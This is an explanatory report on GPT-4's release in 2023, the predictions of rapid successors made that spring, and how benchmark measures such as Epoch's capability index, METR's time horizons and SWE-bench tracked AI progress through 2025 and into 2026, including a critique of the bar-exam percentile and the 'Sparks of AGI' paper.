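# GPT-4 and the predictions of rapid successors, 2023 to 2025

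## GPT-4's release and the reaction in spring 2023

GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Over the following eleven weeks, a group of Microsoft researchers described it as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. In the same period, tens of thousands of people signed a letter asking laboratories to train nothing stronger for six months, and the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for a halt with no end date. Few of these texts contained an explicit forecast, but they seem to reflect an expectation that much stronger systems would arrive soon. That expectation can be checked against the record from March 2023 to December 2025.

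### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

The public knew GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5, as the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. OpenAI built ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022, then trained it further on conversations written by human trainers and on their rankings of alternative replies (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the same two stages for GPT-4: a long stage of next-word prediction on internet and licensed text, then a shorter one using human feedback to make the answers more useful and less harmful.

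GPT-4 could take images as well as text, although customers at launch could send it only text. Otherwise, it differed from GPT-3.5 only in degree. OpenAI said in the launch announcement that users might hardly notice the difference in casual conversation, and that it became clear only when a task was complex enough. Human raters compared the two models' answers to 5,214 user prompts without knowing which model had written which, and preferred GPT-4's on 70.2 percent. GPT-4 still invented facts, made reasoning errors, knew little of events after September 2021, and did not learn from experience. The standard version could handle 8,192 tokens (words or word fragments) at a time, roughly a dozen pages.

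The release dates made progress look faster than it was. GPT-4 came out fifteen weeks after ChatGPT, but OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 about a year before GPT-4's release, as a test run for its rebuilt training system, and had then spent six months adjusting GPT-4's behaviour before releasing it. The previous whole-numbered model, GPT-3, dated from May 2020, so that large step had taken almost three years, but people who measured from ChatGPT saw it happen in a single winter.

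### Why OpenAI expected larger runs to give better models

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers so that it gives higher probability to the text that actually comes next. Researchers call the remaining error, averaged over a body of text, the loss. Earlier work had found that loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows, compute being the total arithmetic that goes into training. OpenAI used this form of the curve:

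L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is compute, b is a negative number, and c is the error that no amount of compute removes, because text is never perfectly predictable. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the removable part of the loss by the same factor, so the returns diminish predictably. With an illustrative b of −0.05, ten times the compute would cut the removable loss by about 11 percent, and a hundred times would cut it by about 21 percent.

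OpenAI fitted this curve to small models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company used the curve to predict the model's final loss, and the prediction was accurate. It then predicted a measure closer to practical skill, the share of short Python programming problems that a model solves on a test called HumanEval. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction for the third-easiest group, which OpenAI published as an example, was very close. The other predictions were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

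This was good evidence that a bigger run would produce a better model, but weak evidence about when. The curve relates performance to compute, and how soon anyone runs ten times the compute depends on money, chips and buildings. A lower loss is also not enough to tell which abilities come with it. OpenAI wrote that some capabilities remained hard to predict, citing a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. The company also withheld the model's size and training compute, citing competition and safety, so outsiders had to guess what a second step of the same size would cost.

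### The exam results

Readers without a technical background could judge GPT-4 by its exam scores, a more familiar measure than loss. OpenAI tested it on exams written for people, without training it specifically for them, and reported its scores alongside those of GPT-3.5. Some of the questions had appeared in the training data, so OpenAI also ran each exam without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

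| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (US lawyers' licensing exam) | 213 of 400 (about 10th percentile) | 298 of 400 (about 90th) |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 149 (about 40th) | 163 (about 88th) |
| SAT Math | 590 of 800 (about 70th) | 700 of 800 (about 89th) |
| GRE Verbal (graduate admission) | 154 of 170 (about 63rd) | 169 of 170 (about 99th) |
| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 (about 54th) | 4 of 6 (about 54th) |
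| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 43 of 150 (31st–33rd) | 87 of 150 (99th–100th) |
| AP Calculus BC (advanced school course) | 1 of 5 (0–7th) | 4 of 5 (43rd–59th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 36 of 150 (10th–19th) | 30 of 150 (6th–12th) |
| Codeforces (competitive programming rating) | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |

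The gains were just as clear on the tests that researchers use for language models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, GPT-4 answered 86.4 percent correctly, compared with 70.0 percent for GPT-3.5 and 75.2 percent for the best model from outside OpenAI. GPT-4 scored 67.0 percent on HumanEval, compared with 48.1 percent for GPT-3.5. On GSM-8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-4 scored 92.0 percent and GPT-3.5 scored 57.1 percent, though OpenAI had included part of the benchmark's training set in GPT-4's training data.

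GPT-4 scored higher than nearly every entrant in a national biology olympiad but in about the bottom tenth on a school mathematics contest, and it solved only 3 of 45 hard problems from the programming site Leetcode. A person's results are not usually this uneven. Exam scores are useful for people because someone with the abilities an exam tests tends to have related abilities too. The table gives little reason to think this holds in the same way for a language model, so OpenAI's description of the exam results as "human-level performance" supported a narrower conclusion than many readers drew.

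### The bar exam percentile

GPT-4's bar exam result spread most widely. In an interview for Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a researcher involved in the work said language models were advancing at a "breathtaking rate". The result was also the most poorly documented. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that OpenAI had cited no source for the 90th percentile figure. The body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. The closest thing to a source was a footnote in a draft paper by the researchers who had run the simulated exam, which mentioned a percentile chart from "a recent exam administration".

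Martínez found that the claim fits a chart for the February sitting of the Illinois bar exam, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of 710 candidates were repeating it. He therefore compared the same score with other groups. He used the Illinois chart for July and, for first-time candidates, a bell curve he estimated from official averages and pass rates.

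| Comparison group | GPT-3.5 overall | GPT-4 overall | GPT-4 multiple choice | GPT-4 essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 2nd | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 1st | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 2nd | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 0th | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(For the last group Martínez gives 45th in his results and 48th in his abstract.) He also reran the multiple-choice half and got 75.6 percent accuracy, against the original team's 75.7. He trusted the essay half less because the original graders, though lawyers, had no training as bar examiners and no official marking scheme, and at first knew whose essays they were marking. The original researchers rejected his conclusion about the percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, but later work on legal AI such as *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) uses his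 figures.

Even after Martínez's correction, GPT-4 almost certainly passed the bar exam. It scored 158 on the multiple-choice half, so it needed only 112 on the essays to reach 270, the most common pass mark, and Martínez's estimates imply that about 19 in 20 first-time candidates score above 112 on the essays. GPT-4 also still improved on GPT-3.5 by about 60 percentile points among first-time candidates, where OpenAI had reported 80. But the claim that it outperformed nine in ten would-be lawyers does not hold up. Martínez's paper came out in March 2024, so people who reacted to GPT-4 in its first weeks, a year earlier, did not have the correction.

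### The sequence of events

Apart from the last entry, everything that followed GPT-4 in this list carries a date within sixteen days of its release.

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- 22 March: the date on both the Microsoft paper, which found "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a six-month pause.
- 29 March: Yudkowsky publishes his article calling for an indefinite shutdown of large training runs.
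- 30 March: the developer Toran Bruce Richards uploads AutoGPT, a program that lets GPT-4 work towards a goal without a person prompting each step.
- 30 May: hundreds of AI experts and public figures sign the Statement on AI Risk, a warning about extinction.

AutoGPT changed what people thought GPT-4 was. A chatbot answers and then waits for the user, but the developers' page for Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* describes an experimental program that strings GPT-4's outputs together to pursue whatever goal the user sets. The program asks the model to break the goal into smaller tasks, carries them out with tools such as a web browser and a file store, and feeds the results back in as the next prompt. Richards had released a first version under another name on 16 March, according to the internet-culture site Know Your Meme, and in April the program went viral, helped by a variant called ChaosGPT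 that someone had told to destroy humanity. Fortune (2023) took AutoGPT and a similar program, both a few weeks old, as a sign of how incredibly fast innovation had become.

AutoGPT was a loop that Richards had written around GPT-4, not a new model, so it had GPT-4's error rate. Errors compound over a series of steps. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time and nothing catches the mistakes, all twenty steps of a task succeed only about 36 percent of the time. AutoGPT showed how quickly one developer could build on a released model, not how quickly the models were improving.

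### How to score the claims

The texts of that spring contain several kinds of statement, and it would be unfair to judge them all by the same standard. A dated forecast names an event and a time. One example is the rumour that GPT-5 would arrive in 2023 and would amount to AGI, which can be checked using the model's release date and a definition of AGI.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) stated that AI systems were "now becoming human-competitive at general tasks", citing the Microsoft paper and OpenAI's technical report. This was a claim about the systems that existed at the time, so what later models could do has no bearing on whether it was true of GPT-4. The claim still contributed to expectations of rapid progress, since a system already close to human level would need little further improvement to reach it.

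In his article, Yudkowsky describes what would follow if GPT-5 were as large a step as GPT-4 had been. He could say this without believing that GPT-5 would be such a step or that it would come soon. If GPT-5 were a smaller step, his claim would remain untested.

Demands are harder to score than predictions because they are neither true nor false. But a call for a six-month pause on training anything stronger than GPT-4 would be pointless if nobody was likely to train such a system for years. It is fair to score the weakest belief about progress that would make the demand reasonable. For the pause letter, that belief is that stronger systems would come soon, not that AGI would arrive by any particular year. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, wrote that the institute "cannot know with certainty" how close AGI was. A demand can also rest on a small chance of a very bad outcome,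 in which case a few years without that outcome do little to refute it.

There are four possible verdicts:

- *Borne out*: events matched the claim, by its own deadline or, where it had none, by December 2025.
- *Too fast*: the claim needed more progress than occurred in the time, or placed existing systems further along than they were.
- *Too slow*: progress outran the claim.
- *Not scorable*: the claim gives nothing to check, its condition never came true, or its deadline falls after December 2025 and it implies nothing definite about the years before.

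Where a claim concerns AGI, its author's own definition applies. Events of 2026 show what came next and leave the verdicts alone.

*GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, a paper from December 2022, tested GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice half of the exam and concluded that a language model would pass that half "in the near future". The paper gave no date, but GPT-4 passed it about three months later, so the prediction was correct. OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10 percent was a claim about current performance, not a prediction. It overstated the model's rank against every group except the February candidates, though the improvement was real.

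## How fast AI advanced from 2023 to 2025

Results on one exam are not enough to judge a prediction about AI in general, and most tests become too easy too quickly to compare GPT-4 with the models of late 2025. Benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers run on models, tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. By then the best models get almost everything right, so the test no longer separates them. GPT-4's score on the MMLU benchmark, for example, left later models less than 14 points to gain.

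Two measures cover the whole period. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The 50% time horizon, from the non-profit evaluator METR, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Both show little progress beyond GPT-4 for most of a year, then rapid progress that was still under way in December 2025.

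### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI builds the index from 41 benchmarks. Different models have scores on different benchmarks, so Epoch uses the models with scores on more than one to work out how hard each benchmark is. Suppose GPT-4 and a second model both have scores on an old benchmark, and the second model and GPT-5 both have scores on a new one. The second model's two scores show how much harder the new benchmark is, so Epoch can place GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common.

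An S-shaped curve links a model's position on the scale to the score Epoch AI expects from it on each benchmark. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) writes out a curve of this kind for a separate mathematics index:

chance of a correct answer = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. With a set to 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. One more unit of ability raises its success rate to 73 percent, two units to 88 percent, and three to 95 percent. Equal steps in ability add less and less to the score as a test nears saturation, and this type of index corrects for that.

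Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the American company Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the unit is arbitrary, a score of 150 does not mean that a model is 20 percent better than one at 125. The table below lists five of the records on Epoch's index. The last two columns are simple arithmetic, with time counted in whole months.

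| Model | Date | ECI | Rise since the row above | Rise per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.9 | 9.0 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 14.1 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 154.7 | 4.7 | 14.1 |

In the eleven months after GPT-4's release, the record rose by 1.1 points, an increase small enough that a different choice of benchmarks might have eliminated it. The other 27.8 points came in the next 22 months.

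Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out fifteen months after GPT-4 and scored 4.2 points higher on the ECI. GPT-5 came out fourteen months after that and scored another 20 points higher, so the second stretch was about five times as fast. This ratio does not depend on where Epoch put the scale's two fixed points, but it does assume that a point means the same thing at both ends of the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that assumption. It compares the ECI to IQ, where the steps from 85 to 100 and from 115 to 130 are equal only because the model behind the test makes them equal. Benchmarks also depend partly on the models of their day, since researchers write new tests around what current models can and cannot do.

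That objection is a good reason not to read the points as amounts of intelligence, but it does less to weaken the finding that scores barely rose in the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. A different scale would have to stretch the gap between those two models about thirteenfold to match the later pace.

### METR's time horizon

METR bases its measure of AI ability on how long tasks take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then ran AI models on the same tasks. The current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than twenty hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human testers are professionals with about five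 years' experience on average, and METR uses the geometric mean of their successful times. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.

METR then fits a curve for each model, which METR (2026), in a March post on its modelling assumptions, writes as:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

The length of the task in human time is t. The fit finds the two other numbers, h and β, where β says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the bracket is zero and the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The task length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time follows from the same fit:

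80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The length of task a model can complete is usually much shorter at an 80 percent success rate than at 50 percent. METR's first figures for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, as the forum user tdko noted in August 2025.

A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, not that it can work alone for two hours. In a January note for METR (2026), one of the main authors complained that many people get this wrong and also overstate how precise the measurements are. The success rate varies by task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer on the first day, and an employee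 who knows the code would often be quicker.

METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, re-estimated fourteen models on the enlarged set of tasks. Six of them mark out the period:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (minutes) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
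| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

The horizon grew by a factor of about 61 (214 / 3.5) from GPT-4 to GPT-5, or 5.9 doublings. The two releases were 877 days apart, so the horizon doubled on average about every 148 days, a little under five months.

### How far to trust the 148 days

The intervals in the table are wide, so the growth rate is uncertain. If GPT-4's true horizon was at the top of its interval and GPT-5's was at the bottom, the horizon grew 17-fold, doubling every 215 days. If GPT-4's was at the bottom and GPT-5's was at the top, it grew 300-fold, doubling every 107 days. Both extremes are unlikely, but even the slower one is rapid growth.

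METR's correction of 3 March 2026 suggests a slightly slower pace. Until then, METR's fitting procedure had penalized steep curves, which METR had not intended to have much effect. The penalty flattened every curve a little, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Removing it cut the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. If GPT-5's horizon fell by the full 20 percent, it would be about 171 minutes, and the doubling time would be 156 days. A small rise in GPT-4's figure would lengthen the doubling time slightly more.

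The choice of tasks matters more than the correction. On METR's original, smaller set, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes, which implies a doubling every 188 days. METR considers the newer set better but says the two probably measure slightly different things. The measurements are weakest for long tasks, because METR has human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relies on estimates for the others. By METR's own analysis, one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of four.

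Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treating those times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant, though the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that lengthens all the task times by the same factor also lengthens GPT-4's and GPT-5's horizons by that factor, so their ratio stays the same.

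A doubling may also reflect more improvement at some points on the scale than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) replaced METR's straight-line link between the logarithm of human time and difficulty for an AI with a flexible curve. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means a 30-minute task is hardly harder for a model than a 2-minute one. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Of the 5.9 doublings from GPT-4 to GPT-5, 3.1 lie below 30 minutes. The factor of 61 is correct as a ratio of task lengths, but it probably exaggerates how much the models improved.

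These results cover only software and research engineering. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential growth but horizons of very different lengths, so a coding horizon is at best partial evidence for a claim about AGI.

### A flat year, then a faster climb

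The doubling time averaged 148 days, but growth was uneven. GPT-4's November 2023 version had almost the same horizon as the original, so on METR's figures nearly all the growth came in the 640 days between that version and GPT-5, when the horizon doubled about every 109 days. METR's fitted trends also show faster growth in more recent periods, with the horizon doubling every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

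The horizon data are too noisy to show when the pace changed. On the original task set, the two versions of GPT-4 had horizons of 5.4 and 8.5 minutes, which would have been visible progress within 2023. The essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that even GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have overlapping intervals, though Sonnet was plainly more capable.

The ECI is the better guide to timing. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, and that METR's trend sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. Epoch's earlier rate is far above the 1.2 points a year in the table of ECI records because its trend line starts in December 2021 and includes the rise to GPT-4. Epoch warns that its values from before 2023 are very uncertain. Measured from GPT-4's release, the pace much more than doubled.

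One plausible reason for the flat stretch is that OpenAI had been well ahead, as the MMLU scores at GPT-4's release suggested. Competitors spent the following months closing the gap, but a measure that records only the best model at each date misses that progress. The nearly flat frontier is therefore weak evidence that the field as a whole stalled.

Epoch returned to the question with a stricter test in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It used four measures: the ECI, METR's horizon, the mathematics index and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a "singularity" curve that goes to infinity on a fixed date, and checked how well each curve predicted later models that were not used in the fit, mainly over the following six months. On the first three measures, a single straight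 line did worse than accelerating curves. Several accelerating curves did about equally well, so the data show that progress sped up but don't give a precise rate. On WeirdML, the straight line did best, but Epoch had only about a year of data from before the likely break in the trend, which makes an acceleration there easy to miss.

### SWE-bench

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in October 2023, tests whether a model can fix real problems reported in open-source Python projects. A fix counts only if the project's own tests pass. The best model at the time solved 1.96 percent of the problems. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a subset that human reviewers had checked for fairness, and the best result on it was 33.2 percent. According to tdko, the top score was about 64 percent in the spring of 2025 and 75 percent that August.

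The first two figures are not directly comparable, because the reviewers had removed unclear or impossible problems and developers had improved the software that feeds a model the relevant files and runs its code. Even so, the rise from 2 percent to 33 percent within ten months, all of it before o1-preview, suggests that AI was advancing before reasoning models arrived. Models seem to have become more useful in practice while the ECI record rose only a few points.

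In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark's Verified subset and said the subset was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates scores. Many of the problems that models kept failing had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. The early rise in scores is too large for either fault to explain, but small differences between models from late 2025 mean little.

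### What reasoning models changed

In March 2023, the known way to build a better model was a larger training run, and OpenAI's curve for predicting GPT-4's loss did not account for anything that happens after training. Starting with o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, much of the improvement came from something other than larger training runs.

A reasoning model starts as an ordinary language model, which developers then put through a long stage of reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results or code with tests. Training makes the lines of reasoning that led to correct answers more probable. Over many rounds, the model comes to write long chains of intermediate steps, in which it often tries another approach or corrects a mistake. These chains require computation for each question,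 because the model may produce thousands of words before its answer. A laboratory can therefore improve results by doing more reinforcement learning or by letting the model work longer, even if the first stage of training stays the same size.

Correcting mistakes matters most on long tasks, as AutoGPT's compounding errors suggested. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, a chain of about 13 steps has an even chance of success, and raising the rate to 99 percent extends that to about 69 steps. In real tasks, steps differ and some errors do no harm, but the arithmetic shows how a modest gain in reliability could lengthen METR's horizon several times over.

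In an April 2026 analysis, Epoch found that two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best described the three accelerating measures. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Longer computation at answer time, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, so Epoch cannot separate their effects using the data. Reasoning models also do not account for the whole change. Epoch's fitted break in the ECI comes five months before o1-preview, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, already stood three points above Claude 3 Opus in June 2024. However, the date of a fitted break is not accurate to the month, and most of the later climb came after o1-preview.

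Reinforcement learning of this kind needs answers that a program can check, which also limits where the gains appear. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics. WeirdML, where a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, is less like the tasks laboratories have been training models for. Epoch suggests that this may be why it shows no acceleration, and that progress on work without checkable answers may have been slower than the headline figures indicate.

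Someone in 2023 might have expected much stronger systems because each training run would be far larger than the last. That person could have been roughly right about the pace of progress but wrong about much of the reason for it.

### What 2026 added

METR soon ran out of hard tasks. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called even the enlarged set "nearly saturated". Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, but only 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks METR had made public. Most of the difference came from four machine-learning tasks on which the model did unusually well. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

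On 20 November METR published an updated chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), crediting The Information, reports that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length was doubling every 3.6 months. The models did much worse on work that called for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

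The ECI shows no comparable surge. Epoch estimates that it has risen 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's in-house version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Both rates are close to the pace of 2024 and 2025.

Anthropic's models may be an exception. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That calculation includes unreleased models. Outsiders cannot check much of it, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says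 that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also said that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, in which case part of the speed-up is a return to normal.

AI agents have shorter time horizons on everyday research work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Staff may have changed which tasks they handed over as the models improved, so the trend is less certain than the level. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes figures like these as proof that METR's chart badly misleads people about what AI can do at work. METR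 had already allowed for a gap by cautioning that its tasks are clean and self-contained, but the size of the gap is striking. OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the two- to four-hour tasks on their own in the same autumn that the benchmark horizon reached a working week.

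## The claim that GPT-4 showed sparks of general intelligence

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a March 2023 paper by Sébastien Bubeck and thirteen colleagues at Microsoft Research, argued that GPT-4 already had an early and incomplete form of general intelligence. The pause letter cited the paper as evidence, and the paper contributed to the expectation of rapid progress. But its claim was about one model at one moment, while the ECI and METR's time horizon measure change from one model to the next. The claim about GPT-4's level and the expectation of rapid progress need separate tests, since one could be right and the other wrong.

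### What the authors claimed

Microsoft had early access because it was building GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing. According to AIwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023), the researchers had six months with an unrestricted version before OpenAI fine-tuned the model for release. Microsoft had also invested $13 billion in OpenAI, so the researchers were evaluating a product in which their employer had a large stake.

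Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023) quotes the paper's definition of AGI as a system with broad capabilities of intelligence, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience, all at or above human level. For intelligence itself, the paper cites a statement that 52 psychologists signed in 1994. The linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, traced that citation to a newspaper editorial in *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023), an episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. The editorial defended intelligence testing after the row over *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book on IQ and social inequality, and denied that the tests were biased against Black Americans. Bender and Hanna thought this discredited the paper's foundations. The source is awkward, but reasoning, planning and learning would appear in most definitions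 of intelligence.

The paper said that GPT-4 "attains a form of general intelligence", citing its reasoning, creativity and deduction, but did not call it a finished AGI. In an interview for Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), Bubeck accepted the label "lowercase" AGI. He considered GPT-4 generally intelligent because it could discuss almost any topic, reason about it and use tools. But it remembered nothing between sessions and could not easily learn new concepts without retraining, and he considered both abilities essential. With memory and learning, he said, it would qualify as AGI in capital letters.

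He did not think an AGI needed a body, or that it had to cope with every environment, since people cannot do that either. He also did not describe GPT-4 as humanlike. It could solve olympiad-level mathematics problems and then make a basic mistake in adding two numbers.

### The eggs, the unicorn and the cat

Ronen Eldan, a mathematician in the group, began as a sceptic. In This American Life's *Greetings, People Of Earth*, he compared earlier language models to his wife, a psychologist who could pass for a mathematician for a couple of minutes by repeating phrases she had picked up from him. The group needed tasks that a model could not pass this way. Standard benchmarks were unsuitable because GPT-4 might have seen the answers in training. Google had hidden an identifying code in BIG-bench, a large set of tests, to reveal whether a model had trained on it, and GPT-4 could reproduce the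 code.

The researchers invented their own tasks. One asked for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. The older ChatGPT proposed balancing the nail on the bottle and the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 suggested starting with the book, arranging the eggs on it in a three-by-three square to spread the weight, then adding the laptop, the bottle, and finally the nail on the bottle's cap. Its answer took account of the objects' shape and fragility, which the question had not mentioned.

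Bubeck then asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams in mathematical papers. The picture was crude, with an oval for the body, rectangles for legs and a small yellow triangle for the horn. His colleague Ece Kamar suspected that GPT-4 had memorised a unicorn from somewhere. The team deleted the horn from the code, turned the animal to face the other way, and gave the altered code to a new session. When asked to add a horn, GPT-4 put it on the head.

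Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, gave GPT-4 a puzzle about what people believe. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box, then leaves too. Lee asked what everyone thinks when the two men return. GPT-4 correctly answered that John expects to find the cat in the basket and Mark expects it to be in the box. It added that the cat thinks it is in the box, and that the box and the basket think nothing.

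The edited unicorn is the best evidence of the three, because GPT-4 could not have relied on a memorised drawing to find the head in code that someone had just changed. The cat puzzle is the weakest, because it is a version of a famous psychological test, and GPT-4's training data probably included many like it.

### Planning and other weaknesses

Bubeck's favourite example of failure was a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, which equals 588. The task is to change one digit so that the total becomes another number, such as 615, which is 27 higher. Adding one to the 3 raises the total by 7, adding one to the 7 raises it by 3, and adding one to the 21 raises it by 27, so the answer is to change 21 to 22. A solver has to try several changes and check each before choosing one. GPT-4 picked a digit more or less at random. The wrong answer then became part of the text from which it predicted its next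 words, so it tended to justify the mistake rather than correct it.

Bubeck concluded from this that next-word prediction might be enough for training, but that a model would need something extra when producing answers if it was to plan and revisit its mistakes. Reasoning models, which arrived eighteen months later with o1-preview, supplied much of what he had in mind.

GPT-4 also gave the researchers the wrong location for a McDonald's at Seattle's airport, placing it with complete confidence near gate C2 instead of B3. It was terrible at noughts and crosses. Bubeck said nobody knew whether such errors could eventually be fixed or were a fatal flaw in language models.

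Bubeck was less careful about programming. GPT-4 had beaten every human user of a practice site for Amazon's job interviews, and he called it "absolutely superhuman at coding". GPT-4's very low Codeforces rating and the first SWE-bench results, later that year, contradict that claim. Bubeck had also explained that the interview result could mislead because interview tests don't check for abilities that every human candidate has, such as remembering yesterday's work.

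### Objections to the evidence

Nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI could test the version in the paper. Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of a New York Times article from May 2023, made this point and reported Microsoft's statement that the public version was less powerful. Outsiders could support the paper's claim by showing that the released GPT-4 passed the same tasks, but they couldn't refute it, because Microsoft could blame any failure on the later fine-tuning.

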